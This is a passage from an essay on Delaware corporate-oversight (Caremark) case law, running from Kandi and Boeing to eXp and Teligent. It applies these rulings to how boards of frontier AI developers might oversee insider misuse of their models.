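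Documents that favour the directors may help them less, because the company chooses what to hand over. Slights (2019) refused in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* to let directors use records selected this way to contradict a complaint's well-supported allegations.

Company lawyers Zeberkiewicz and Greco soon advised boards to document their deliberations and their responses to problems. Savitt, McLeod and Reddy (2020) reported in *Citing Thin Board Record* that the judge in the Kandi case had treated missing documents as evidence against the directors. This gives boards a reason to discuss safety, but also to make their minutes look good, which a secretary can do by adding a line about safety to every set, even if no director has learned anything.

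### Kandi's audit committee

Kandi's formal oversight consisted of an audit committee of three directors, an internal audit department, a code of ethics and an outside auditor. But the auditor had no other clients, and the US audit regulator later penalised it over its audits for 2010 to 2012. Kandi had sold goods to a business owned by the chief executive's son and recorded the sales under other names. Officers and employees also held millions of dollars of company cash in their personal bank accounts.

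In March 2014 Kandi disclosed that its controls were inadequate, particularly for transactions with insiders, and promised to fix them. The audit committee met twice that May, for forty-five and forty minutes. It next met for fifty minutes in March 2015 and then for thirty minutes in March 2016, each time because the annual report was due. At the 2016 meeting, managers described Kandi's dealings with an affiliated company as mainly battery sales. Two weeks later, without meeting again, the committee approved more than $42 million of transactions with that company. In March 2017 Kandi announced that investors could not rely on nearly three years of its financial statements.

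Kandi's directors argued that a stockholder cannot win by saying a board should have had a better system. They cited a 2015 ruling in favour of the directors of General Motors, which had recalled 28 million vehicles over faulty ignition switches. But the General Motors board had regularly reviewed the company's main risks and received presentations on product safety. Laster thought Kandi's committee could not have done its work in the time it spent, and he inferred it had simply followed management. Directors may rely on managers in good faith, but he did not think this allowed them to depend on managers completely.

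The suit survived even though the corrected accounts did not change Kandi's net income and a federal court had dismissed related securities fraud claims. Laster held that the company could seek incidental losses, such as the cost of correcting its accounts and defending lawsuits. An oversight suit can therefore go forward without a disaster like Blue Bell's.

*Three Is Not A Trend* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) argued that Kandi's committee was nothing like the vast majority of audit committees. That seems right. A committee that met every quarter and sometimes questioned what managers told it would have been much harder to attack, even if it had missed the same transactions.

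### Directors who had the warnings

The directors of Clovis Oncology knew a great deal about their company's main risk. Clovis had no products on the market and three drugs in development, the most promising of which was Roci, a lung-cancer treatment. Clovis was racing AstraZeneca to win approval for this type of drug, in a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year.

The key measure in Roci's clinical trial was the share of patients whose tumours shrank, with the shrinkage confirmed by a second scan. The board's own papers showed that Clovis's managers were including unconfirmed cases, which made the drug look better. In June 2014 managers told the directors that the rate was 58 percent and would improve as patients had their second and third scans. A later slide marked the rate "Unconfirmed", and another compared Roci's rate, which combined confirmed and unconfirmed cases, with AstraZeneca's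 confirmed rate.

Clovis kept telling the public that the rate was about 60 percent. In July 2015 it raised more than $316 million with a prospectus that gave this figure and that every director had signed. A week earlier, managers had received final data showing 42 percent. In November, after the FDA insisted on confirmed cases, Clovis announced that the true rate was as low as 28 to 34 percent. Its shares lost 70 percent of their value, more than $1 billion, and it later abandoned the drug.

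The Supreme Court had already reversed Slights's Blue Bell decision when he ruled on the Clovis suit. He doubted that the stockholders could prove a no-system claim, because a board committee oversaw compliance with FDA rules and the whole board reviewed the trial at every meeting. But he let the ignored-warning claim proceed. Several directors were experts in the field, and one had run many early trials of new treatments. The board had also relied on the rate to raise money. From these facts he inferred that the directors understood the rate and knew that managers were misreporting it.

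A warning counts as a red flag only if a careful observer would see it. Slights added that a careful director watches the company's mission-critical regulatory issues, so a warning about one of those is harder to overlook innocently than one about something minor. The importance of a risk therefore affects both kinds of oversight claim.

The directors argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed results at an interim stage, and Slights left that argument for later in the case. He also warned that the stockholders might struggle to prove that bad oversight caused the loss, because Roci might have failed even with good oversight.

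Stockholders sued AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor later renamed Cencora, over a subsidiary whose business was itself illegal. BLB&G's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. CHOU (AmerisourceBergen)*, an account by the stockholders' lawyers, alleges that the subsidiary pooled the surplus left in vials of cancer drugs and used it to fill extra syringes in unsterile conditions. More than 32,000 syringes contained bacteria or foreign particles. AmerisourceBergen had left the whole programme out of its standard regulatory audits. The subsidiary pleaded guilty, paid a criminal fine of $208 million and forfeited another $52 million.

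The stockholders alleged that the board had no reporting system for this business and that the information it did receive showed serious problems. The judge, Glasscock, later described them as alleging that the board had let a division act as, "in effect, a criminal enterprise". In August 2020 he allowed the suit to proceed. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Sustains Derivative Action Alleging Caremark Claims* explains that the facts alleged supported an inference that directors and officers had consciously disregarded red flags.

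The stockholders still lost. Soon after the ruling, AmerisourceBergen's board assigned one director, Dennis Nally, to investigate the claims. In November 2023 the court ended the case at Nally's request, finding that the investigation was independent, reasonable and in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that decision in a one-paragraph order, *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc* (Traynor, 2024).

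### Which risks are mission-critical

Strine called food safety Blue Bell's "most central" consumer-safety and legal-compliance issue and said it was intrinsically critical to the company's business, but he did not define a mission-critical risk. The Blue Bell and Clovis rulings suggest a working test based on how much the business depends on one product, how closely the law regulates that product, and how serious a failure would be.

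Blue Bell and Clovis meet all three criteria. Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, and Clovis had nothing else as promising as Roci, so one failure could ruin either company. Detailed federal rules governed both products. Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream killed people, and a cancer drug could too if its maker overstated how well it worked and played down a dangerous side effect.

Regulation probably matters most. Slights kept the Citigroup ruling's distinction between business risk and lawbreaking, and said that boards must oversee a mission-critical operation more rigorously when outside regulation governs it. But regulation alone cannot be enough, because every company has to follow rules on matters such as parking and record-keeping, and nobody expects a board committee for each.

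Courts have been more flexible about whether a company must depend on one product. AmerisourceBergen had several businesses, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, which makes many kinds of aircraft. Kandi's failure concerned its accounts, which every listed company must keep accurately whatever it sells. A large food company that earns 2 percent of its revenue from ice cream would therefore be unwise to assume that listeria is too small a matter for its board. Frontier AI developers depend heavily on their models, but it is less clear whether misuse by their own staff counts as mission-critical.

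### What directors still decide

Strine said that directors have wide discretion to fit their oversight system to their industry and resources, as long as they try to have a reasonable one at board level. Blue Bell's board could have assigned food safety to a committee or handled it itself, and asked for reports every quarter or twice a year. If it had set up such a system in good faith and still missed the listeria, because the tests were poor or Kruse lied, the claim would probably have failed.

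The ruling did not make bad faith easier to establish, either. Strine called the stockholder's burden "onerous" even at the pleading stage. WilmerHale's *Another Reminder From Delaware About the Duty of Oversight* (2019) concluded that the Blue Bell and Clovis rulings had not changed the duty, and a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance took the same view after the Kandi ruling.

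They were right about the legal standard, but the evidence that can satisfy it at the pleading stage had changed. In 2018 an experienced judge thought that manuals, audits and general discussions of operations were enough to defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system, but they are no longer enough when the risk is mission-critical.

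## 2021: the Boeing 737 MAX case

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors, and in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the suit proceed on both kinds of oversight claim. She found enough in the complaint to suggest that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety and had then ignored the first crash.

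The Boeing case suggested that almost any board could fail the Marchand test, even one with eminent directors and plenty of lawyers at one of the world's largest manufacturers. The lapses of Blue Bell's directors had been easy to dismiss as small-town informality because Blue Bell was a family-run ice-cream company.

### The aircraft

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a program called MCAS to push the nose back down automatically, but left it out of the pilots' manuals. MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly.

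Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 later crashed with 157 aboard. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. In January 2021, as Zurn recounted in her later door-plug ruling, Boeing resolved a federal criminal charge over the Federal Aviation Administration's evaluation of the aircraft. It agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. The stockholders put Boeing's total losses above $20 billion.

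The lead plaintiffs were New York State's pension fund for public employees and a Colorado fund for police officers and firefighters. Before filing their main complaint, they inspected more than 600,000 pages of Boeing's internal records.

### What the board did not have

Zurn treated airplane safety as mission-critical for Boeing and compared its board with Blue Bell's, point by point.

No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but it concentrated on financial risk and did not regularly address airplane safety. Several US airlines already had board committees on safety, but Boeing's board did not form one until after the second crash.

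Safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda either. The directors often discussed the 737 MAX, but mainly how fast Boeing could build it and how well it was selling. They argued that they had also talked about quality and safety in these discussions. Zurn thought that passing references and slogans fell well short of the oversight that Marchand required.

Boeing also had no rule requiring managers to tell the board about safety problems. Managers reported when they chose to, and Zurn described what they sent as "one-sided at best and false at worst". Boeing had internal safety reviews and ways for employees to complain, but the findings and complaints went only to managers. Workers at the 737 MAX factory had raised concerns about exhaustion, pressure to meet the production schedule and the safety of the planes, but according to the plaintiffs' complaint, the directors never heard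 about these concerns.

The directors also pointed to the FAA, which had certified the aircraft. As in Marchand, a regulator's work could not replace the board's own. The defence was even weaker at Boeing because the stockholders alleged that the company had considerable influence over the FAA and that the FAA often let it regulate itself.

This left the board dependent on Dennis Muilenburg, its chairman and Boeing's chief executive. He first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash on 5 November 2018, a week after it happened. His message did not mention MCAS or its reliance on one sensor. Zurn wrote that the board "passively accepted" his assurances and did not ask for more.

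For AI companies, the most relevant feature of the case is the board's dependence on the chief executive for news of the central danger. The directors of a frontier developer may have no independent way to learn what its unreleased models can do or what staff are doing with them. A chief executive who is merely too optimistic can leave such a board badly informed, and one who is misusing the model can decide whether the board finds out. Boeing's directors learned about the crash from the news, but an executive at an AI company could secretly alter a model without anyone outside noticing. A stockholder might then have no warning to point to and would have to rely on the no-system claim.

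Much of the case against Boeing's directors came from what was missing in the records. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, stressed that the ruling focused on what the documents showed the board had done and had not done, "or at least did not document doing". Zurn inferred that if the company had not produced a document helpful to the directors, no such document existed. Courts had drawn that inference before, and it seems fairer here than it might for a smaller company. It is hard to believe that Boeing's board regularly discussed safety and left almost no trace of it in hundreds of thousands of pages, whereas a few pages of minutes from an ice-cream maker can easily omit a conversation.

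### The first crash as a red flag

The ignored-warning claim covered the four months between the crashes. It was consistent with the no-system claim because the directors did not need a reporting system to learn of the Lion Air crash. Otherwise the two claims would seem to conflict, since the AmSouth decision described directors who have a reporting system and consciously fail to monitor it. Zurn left open whether the stockholders' broader version of the ignored-warning claim was legally sound, but held that the board had ignored the crash and what it revealed about the aircraft.

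Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November 2018, and the press soon reported that the company had withheld information about it. The directors held an optional call about the crash on 23 November. In February 2019 they postponed any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs. On Zurn's reading of the complaint, they had treated the crash as a publicity and litigation problem when they should have been asking whether the plane was safe to fly.

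*Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* (Abrams and Shindel, 2021) gave the directors' quite different account. It argued that Muilenburg had briefed the board repeatedly, that the November call was a special meeting devoted entirely to Lion Air, and that Boeing's engineers and the FAA had both concluded that the 737 MAX could keep flying. It also argued that information was slow to arrive because the Indonesian authorities first had to recover the wreck from the sea.

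This could have been a good defence at trial. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers, and few directors could have overruled Boeing's engineers on a question of flight control. But directors can ask why a new plane has crashed, whether one faulty sensor could bring down another, and who has checked the answer. The complaint suggested that Boeing's directors had not asked. Abrams and Shindel replied that the stockholders' only evidence on grounding was that the minutes did not mention it. That evidence was enough to defeat a motion to dismiss, but might not have been enough later.

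### The directors' own words

Courts usually have to infer from what directors did or didn't do that they knew they were failing in their duty. Zurn wrote that "no inference is needed" in this case, because the board's own words showed that it knew it should have had ways to receive and consider safety information.

She relied partly on an email that one director, Arthur Collins, sent in March 2019, after the second crash. He proposed that the board spend an entire two-day meeting reviewing quality at Boeing. The proposal shows that he understood quality and safety to be matters for the board, and he may also have been admitting that the board had neglected them.

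The other evidence was press interviews that David Calhoun, the lead director, gave in 2019. According to the complaint, he said that the board met very quickly after the Lion Air crash, weighed the safety of the 737 MAX and considered whether to ground it, and that the board met within a day of the Ethiopian crash. The D&O Diary's *Boeing and the Ongoing Evolution of Director Responsibilities* (2021) reports that Zurn called each of these statements false.

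Calhoun's statements mattered because they described what a responsible board would do after a crash. If he knew the board had not done those things, his description suggests that he understood its duty and knew it had fallen short. A director who had never thought safety was the board's concern would have had little reason to make up such an account.

Three days after the ruling, the directors asked Zurn to clarify that she had not made findings of fact. Their motion quoted more of the interviews. Calhoun had said that Muilenburg briefed the board "very, very quickly" after the first crash, but had not claimed that the board met within 24 hours. He had said that after the second crash, the board met within a day of learning that MCAS might be involved. The board learned this on the evening of 12 March and met the next morning, when it recommended grounding the plane. Collins had written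 that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic problem with quality.

The transcripts make the charge about the second crash look weak. They do less to weaken the charge about the first, because the earliest briefing in the record came a week after that crash, which was not very quick given that 189 people had died. Collins's email could be an admission or a sensible reaction to a disaster. Abrams and Shindel warned that directors would stop proposing improvements after an accident if courts treated the proposals as evidence of bad faith. That is a real drawback of Zurn's reasoning, although a board that stayed silent after two crashes would probably look worse.

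The stockholders needed a case against at least half the board, but Calhoun's interviews are much better evidence of what he knew than of what his colleagues knew. The defendants did not press this point in their motion. The case against the other directors rested more heavily on the missing committee, the missing agenda items and the months of inaction.

The directors were right about the limits of the ruling. Zurn was deciding whether a complaint could go forward and had heard no witnesses, so her statement that the board had "publicly lied" was not a finding, though it reads like one.

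### The claims against the officers

Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had failed to show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue them, a question courts consider separately for each claim. The dismissal did not clear the officers of wrongdoing. Muilenburg remained a defendant because he had also been a director. Zurn also dismissed a claim that the board should not have let him keep his unvested share awards when he left in December 2019.

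Oddly, outside directors who met several times a year still had to defend themselves, while the officers who ran the company every day did not. The board kept control of any claim against those officers but later gave it up. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022), which ended the suit, Boeing released its own claims against its directors, officers and employees over the design of the 737 MAX and the crashes. If an AI company settled an oversight suit on similar terms, it could lose the right to recover anything from the people who misused the model.

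### Who paid

The two sides settled on 5 November 2021, less than two months after the ruling, for $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing. According to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021), stockholders would receive no direct payment.

The directors paid nothing toward the settlement. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) quotes the agreement, which obliged only the insurers to pay, and ranks the settlement as probably the sixth largest in any derivative suit up to then. The plaintiffs' lawyers had said they would ask for up to $29.7 million, and Zurn awarded them $18.26 million out of the settlement. That left Boeing with about $219 million, or roughly 37 cents for each of its 587 million shares.

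Joel Friedlander, a lawyer for the stockholders, explained the settlement amount to Zurn in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). Boeing had $550 million of insurance for its directors and officers, but about half of it could also cover claims against the company itself. The directors most likely to lose did not have personal wealth on that scale. If the stockholders had insisted that individuals contribute, he said, there would have been no insurer-funded settlement.

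Friedlander also acknowledged weaknesses in his own case. He thought it would be very difficult to prove that bad-faith oversight had caused the first crash. The stockholders would have had to show that a proper reporting system would have revealed the flaw in MCAS in time to change the plane. He considered the claim about the months after the Lion Air crash stronger, but it was worth much less than $20 billion. Even a board that acted at once would have had to ground and repair the fleet, so Boeing could have recovered only the extra costs of acting late, such as those of the Ethiopian crash and perhaps of a longer grounding.

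So the claim that most alarmed other boards was the one the stockholders' own lawyer least expected to prove. Stockholders of an AI company would face the same problem. They might easily show that the board had no reports on internal use of the company's models, but still struggle to prove that such reports would have exposed a careful employee who was hiding the misuse.

The stockholders had another reason to settle. Friedlander had no doubt that Boeing's board would otherwise appoint a special committee to take over the claims. The committee's investigation could have halted the suit for a long time while legal costs used up the insurance. He did not expect the committee to find the case worthless, but it might have settled for less.

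No court found Boeing's directors liable. They denied all wrongdoing, and the final judgment of March 2022 provides that the settlement is not evidence of wrongdoing. Zurn approved the settlement as fair to Boeing, which required her to weigh the claims but not decide them.

### The reforms

The settlement also required changes to how Boeing's board worked. Boeing had already made some of them after the crashes, and the agreement turned several into binding commitments. Zurn and Lieff Cabraser, one of the stockholders' law firms, list the main ones:

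- An independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board oversees the safety of Boeing's products.
- The chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer must report to that committee.
- At least three directors must have experience or expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and Boeing had to add one new director with such a background.
- The by-laws require different people to serve as chief executive and chair of the board.
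- For five years, an ombudsperson hears employees' concerns, including any about interference with the safety work that Boeing staff do on the FAA's behalf.

Boeing also had to publish annual reports on its safety improvements, according to Carrier Management (2021).

The first two reforms supply what Zurn found missing in the boardroom, and the mandatory reports probably matter most. A separate chair can still depend entirely on the chief executive for information. Under the settlement, two senior officers must report to the committee whether or not the chief executive wants them to. Their reports are not fully independent, because both officers work for management and the ombudsperson reports to one of them. But they give the directors a second source of information, which directors with engineering experience are better able to question. The reports also create a record of what the board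 was told, and that record helped the directors when stockholders sued again over the 2024 door-plug accident.

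## 2021 to 2026: crimes by outsiders, misconduct by employees and executives

The Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing cases arose from problems with the companies' own products. When an employee misuses an AI model, the model may be working perfectly, and the company may be the main victim. The closest Delaware precedents come from two groups of cases decided since 2021. In one group, hackers broke into a company's computers, and the directors won. In the other, employees, contractors or executives committed misconduct, and the outcome depended largely on what the people above them did once they knew about it.

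### Hackers at SolarWinds and Marriott

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Its main product, Orion, needs access to customers' systems, which made it a good way for hackers to get into them. According to a stockholder complaint, Russian hackers reached the system where SolarWinds built Orion, perhaps as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in Orion's routine updates. The company said the attack affected up to 18,000 customers. After the news came out in December 2020, SolarWinds' shares lost almost 40 percent of their value.

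In the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity. Two committees were responsible for the subject, but neither reported to the board about it. Managers briefed one committee in February 2019, and it listed a possible follow-up, which never took place. Until November 2019, one of the company's passwords was "solarwinds123".

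The suit still failed. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery, who had let the AmerisourceBergen suit proceed two years earlier, agreed that cybersecurity is mission-critical for companies that provide software online. But he saw no sign that SolarWinds had broken a law. The stockholders cited guidance from the federal securities regulator, which dealt with what companies disclose about cyber risk, and a New York Stock Exchange guide, which was not binding. He reasoned that without a legal obligation, directors must judge for themselves how much effort to spend on preventing crimes by third parties, so the risk of such crimes was a business risk, like Citigroup's mortgages.

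He also thought the board had done just enough to have a reporting system. The two committees were not shams, and one had discussed the subject. Poor reporting between a committee and the board is not an utter failure to have a system. He called the committees' conduct "far from ideal" in hindsight but thought it suggested carelessness, which the company's exculpation clause covered. Even if the committee members had acted in bad faith, that would not necessarily have counted against the other directors.

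Glasscock also found no red flag that the directors had ignored. He treated the 2019 briefing, which described cyberattacks as a general danger, as an example of oversight. An outsider had emailed the company's technical staff about the password, but the complaint did not suggest that any director had heard about the email. SolarWinds created a board committee on cybersecurity soon after the attack, but he refused to read this as an admission that the board had previously neglected the subject. A year earlier, however, Zurn had treated a Boeing director's proposal for a safety review as evidence against the board.

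Glasscock relied partly on a 2021 decision about Marriott, the hotel company, which had also had a data breach. The judge in that case accepted that oversight claims might extend to cybersecurity as the law developed. But the stockholders had not shown that Marriott's directors knowingly let it break the law, and the company was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". Glasscock also doubted whether an attack by malicious outsiders could be connected closely enough to the board for directors to be liable. He left that question open, and said he could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for a business risk. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in Valihura's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023).

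SolarWinds's directors escaped liability for 26 months of silence on cybersecurity partly because the company had committees responsible for it, whereas Blue Bell had none for food safety. Another difference was that detailed rules governed ice cream, while the complaint identified none that told SolarWinds how to secure its software. An AI developer's directors could defend themselves by pointing to a similar lack of rules only while the law left internal access to its models up to them.

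### An officer's own duties at McDonald's

A company's managers have authority over its employees but not over hackers. In 2023 the Court of Chancery considered what an executive owes the company when misconduct spreads among the employees for whom that executive is responsible.

David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Workers at its restaurants filed complaints of sexual harassment with a federal agency in 2016 and 2018, and staged a walkout and a strike over it. Former managers at headquarters said that human resources ignored complaints about colleagues and executives. At a party in November 2018, Fairhurst himself pulled an employee onto his lap in front of more than thirty colleagues. McDonald's said it had a zero-tolerance policy, but a board committee let him stay with a final written warning and the loss of half his target bonus. The company dismissed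 him a year later after another incident.

Stockholders sued both Fairhurst and the directors. Fairhurst argued that only directors have an oversight duty, but Laster (2023) disagreed in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Boards depend on officers for information, so the reasons for giving directors the duty apply at least as strongly to officers, who run the company every day. An officer must try in good faith to have a system that provides the information needed for the job, must not consciously ignore red flags, and must deal with them or report them upward.

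The duty generally covers only the officer's own area. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, while a head of human resources is responsible for how it treats its staff. But Laster added that an especially serious warning might oblige an officer to speak up about someone else's area. A stockholder suing an officer must show bad faith, as in a suit against a director.

Laster also held that Fairhurst's own harassment could breach his duty of loyalty, because he acted for selfish reasons and not for the company. His harassment made it easier to infer that he had knowingly ignored harassment by others. A head of model security who secretly used a restricted model for private gain would similarly struggle to claim not to have noticed colleagues doing the same.

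The stockholders won that ruling but lost the case. In a later decision, Laster accepted that the directors had probably seen red flags but found that they had responded. McDonald's had revised its harassment policy, hired outside experts, and set up new training and a hotline. Since the directors did not face a substantial likelihood of liability, they could decide impartially whether the company should sue Fairhurst, so the court dismissed the claim against him too in a third ruling.

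The board's response did not have to be perfect. The directors avoided liability even though they had made an exception to a zero-tolerance policy for the executive in charge of enforcing it. Their response also protected Fairhurst from the stockholders' lawsuit, even though Laster had found a valid claim against him. McDonald's itself could still have sued him, as it sued its former chief executive to recover severance pay.

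### What Segway's president did not have to answer for

The McDonald's ruling raised the possibility that officers would be easier to sue than directors. Segway, which makes personal vehicles, tested this by suing Judy Cai, its former president and, before that, its vice president of finance. After she left, Segway found that what she had told its parent company about customers and sales did not match its own records, and that it had wrongly recorded much of the money customers owed.

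The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in December 2023. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues explain in *2024 Caremark Developments* that the court held officers, like directors, liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith, and found no bad faith. Cai had allegedly ignored problems with customers, sales and unpaid bills, but not evidence of lawbreaking. The court called these problems "generic financial matters" and not the kind of warning that can support an oversight claim.

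Segway lost even though it brought the suit itself and so did not have to satisfy the demand rule. An AI company's officers are therefore unlikely to owe damages for poor oversight merely because they ignored signs that staff were wasting computing time or using a model for hobbies. They could still owe damages for gross negligence.

### The cover-up alleged at eXp

The case most like an executive hiding insider misuse involves eXp World Holdings, which runs a real-estate brokerage whose agents are independent contractors. Agents who recruit others receive a share of the revenue those recruits generate. The company's founder, Glenn Sanford, was its chief executive and chairman, and his bonus depended partly on the network of agents below him.

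According to the complaint, two of eXp's top agents drugged and sexually assaulted other agents at company events from at least 2018. Both men were in Sanford's network. The stockholder who sued, a Los Angeles pension fund, alleged that Sanford had covered up the assaults and that the other directors had let them go on. It did not accuse any defendant of assaulting anyone.

One agent's account of being drugged drew hundreds of comments on Facebook in September 2020, including seven from women who described similar experiences. eXp ended its contract with one of the two men but kept paying him his share of revenue. It kept the other, allegedly because a third agent threatened to leave with about a fifth of the company's agents. In October an agent sent an eleven-page memo describing at least seven incidents to three executives, one of whom was a director. The complaint alleges that Sanford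 read it. In November the audit committee chair asked whether anyone knew of material allegations of discrimination, and Sanford said he did not.

By April 2022 twenty agents had reported assaults to one director, who kept pressing the issue. She consulted the company's outside lawyers and then urged the board to hire a law firm to investigate, but the board had five eXp employees do it. Sanford allegedly told her that the matter would be in the newspapers for three to five days and then disappear. She had been asked to stay on the board before she spoke up, but a board committee then decided not to nominate her for re-election. eXp suspended the second man in February 2023, the day after four agents sued the company.

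In *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*, McCormick (2026), the head of the Court of Chancery, let most of the case proceed and treated the claim against Sanford as one of active disloyalty. Besides failing to act, Sanford had allegedly hidden the assaults from other directors and got rid of the one who reported them. A fiduciary who knows of a wrong and conceals it is disloyal, whatever reporting system the company has.

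The other directors faced a claim that they had ignored warnings. They argued that they had responded by ending one man's contract, investigating, and eventually suspending the other. McCormick thought these steps were so weak that they suggested the directors had decided not to do anything meaningful. Boards that had won earlier cases had acted much faster. GoPro recalled a faulty product days after videos of the defect appeared, and the McDonald's board acted within a month of learning of the problem. At eXp, nearly two years passed between the first reports and the internal investigation.

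The minutes did not help the directors either. No board or committee minutes mentioned the assaults until May 2022, and the directors said this showed they had not known. McCormick was not persuaded, partly because a fellow director said she had raised the matter with them in early 2021. At Blue Bell, the lack of any mention in the minutes suggested that the directors had heard nothing, whereas at eXp it might equally mean that someone had left the discussion out. The readings differ because only eXp's board had a witness against it, although it could seem unfair that directors may lose under either one.

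The ruling also made it easier to get past the demand rule. McCormick held that a stockholder can show a director's "substantial likelihood of liability" by stating a valid claim supported by specific facts, although the phrase seems to require good odds of winning. eXp's board had six members when the suit began, so the fund had to disqualify three. The defendants did not defend Sanford's impartiality. A second director, Randall Miles, faced a valid claim himself. The third was an agent who earned two-thirds of her income from eXp, and Sanford could end her contract.

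McCormick rejected one claim, in which the fund argued that Sanford, his former wife and two other directors, who together held about half the shares, owed an oversight duty as controlling stockholders. She found no Delaware case that had imposed such a duty, and thought it would push controlling stockholders to second-guess the board constantly. On this reasoning, a founder who controls an AI company's votes would owe an oversight duty only as a director or officer.

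### When personal misconduct is disloyalty

Six weeks before the eXp ruling, another judge of the same court took a different view of workplace misconduct. Credit Glory, a small company with two directors, owed about $1.6 million after a New York court found it liable for sexual harassment by one of them, Christopher Lundgren. The other director sued to make Lundgren repay the company. In *Brola v. Lundgren* (2025), the court dismissed the suit. It reasoned that harassment is misconduct between individuals, governed by employment law, and that treating it as disloyalty would turn company law into a general moral code. It also thought that a wrong "any midlevel manager" could commit did not involve an officer's special powers.

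That last argument would matter a great deal at an AI company. Suppose a chief executive uses an unreleased model to spy on a personal enemy. Hundreds of engineers may have the same access, so the chief executive did not need any special power to do it. On Credit Glory's reasoning, this might be a crime but not a breach of duty to the company.

McCormick rejected the argument. When an officer embezzles, courts ask whether the officer acted against the company's interests, not whether a junior manager could have reached the same money. Delaware judges have found it disloyal to use company resources for personal reasons or to use the company's confidential information to compete with it. Private use of a company's model is similar to both.

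The motive does not have to be greed, either. McCormick quoted Allen, who wrote in 1989 that hatred, envy or pride could also lead a director astray. But Sanford's alleged benefit was financial, so the eXp ruling does not settle whether a gain in power counts as a personal benefit when a court decides whether the board is impartial.

The disagreement may not last. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *When Does an Officer's Sexual Harassment of Employees Constitute a Fiduciary Breach?* (2026) said the law was in flux after the eXp ruling, and The D&O Diary's *Del. Court* described McCormick's opinion as plainly written with the Delaware Supreme Court in mind. The conflict is also narrower than it looks because, as McCormick pointed out, the claim against Sanford was about concealment and retaliation. A court could therefore accept the Credit Glory ruling and still let that claim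 proceed.

### What Teligent's managers left off the slides

Sanford's fellow directors had received warnings. At Teligent, a generic drug maker, two officers allegedly kept the first warning from the board, which had no system that would have brought it to the directors' attention.

Teligent had to comply with FDA rules to sell its products. Between 2016 and 2021, the agency inspected its main plant repeatedly and found more violations over time, from five in 2016 to fifteen possible violations in 2021. The company filed for bankruptcy six weeks after the last inspection report. No board committee was responsible for FDA compliance. The audit committee met thirty times between 2017 and 2021, and none of the minutes mention FDA compliance.

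The board met less than a week after the first inspection report. Before the meeting, the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, noticed that the slides did not mention the inspection and suggested adding it. The chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, replied that slides would make it look as if they knew exactly where they were going, and they left it out. The first sign that the board discussed the agency's findings is in minutes from November 2017, more than a year later. At that meeting, Grenfell-Gardner chose to mention a newer inspection and said he expected no harm to future approvals.

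The complaint could quote these emails because an administrator appointed by the bankruptcy court had taken control of the company and its records. McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, explained that the demand rule also did not apply, because the company was now suing its own former leaders. She let the case proceed against the directors, Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson, but dismissed it against the chief financial officer.

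The no-system claim against the directors survived. The law firm Reed Smith quotes McCormick's view that the board's conduct was "about as close to an utter failure" as it gets. The directors pointed to times when managers had told them about the inspections. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that this was not enough, because managers could decide whether and when to tell them.

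According to Jenner & Block, McCormick dismissed the ignored-warning claim against the directors because the board did not seem to have understood how serious the findings were. Stronger evidence that directors had no reporting system makes it harder to show that they knowingly ignored warnings. Boeing's stockholders avoided this difficulty because the first crash was public news.

FDA compliance was part of the two officers' jobs, and they knew about the violations but allegedly failed to tell the board. The chief financial officer had ignored a suggestion to widen the audit committee's duties, but he was not responsible for compliance with drug rules. If an AI company never decides which executive is responsible for internal access to its models, a claim against any executive, except perhaps the chief executive, could be harder to bring.

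The case may still go to trial. The remaining defendants asked to argue that the company's documents showed they had not utterly failed to have a reporting system. McCormick (2026), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, refused in August to decide that question without a trial, because the facts were in dispute and the claims depended on what people had intended. The only argument she allowed was that part of the suit was filed too late.

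### Theft by an employee, or a secret kept by leaders

Suppose an engineer at an AI company secretly uses an unreleased model to steal from banks. If no law required controls on internal access and no warning had reached the board, the directors would have a strong defence under SolarWinds.

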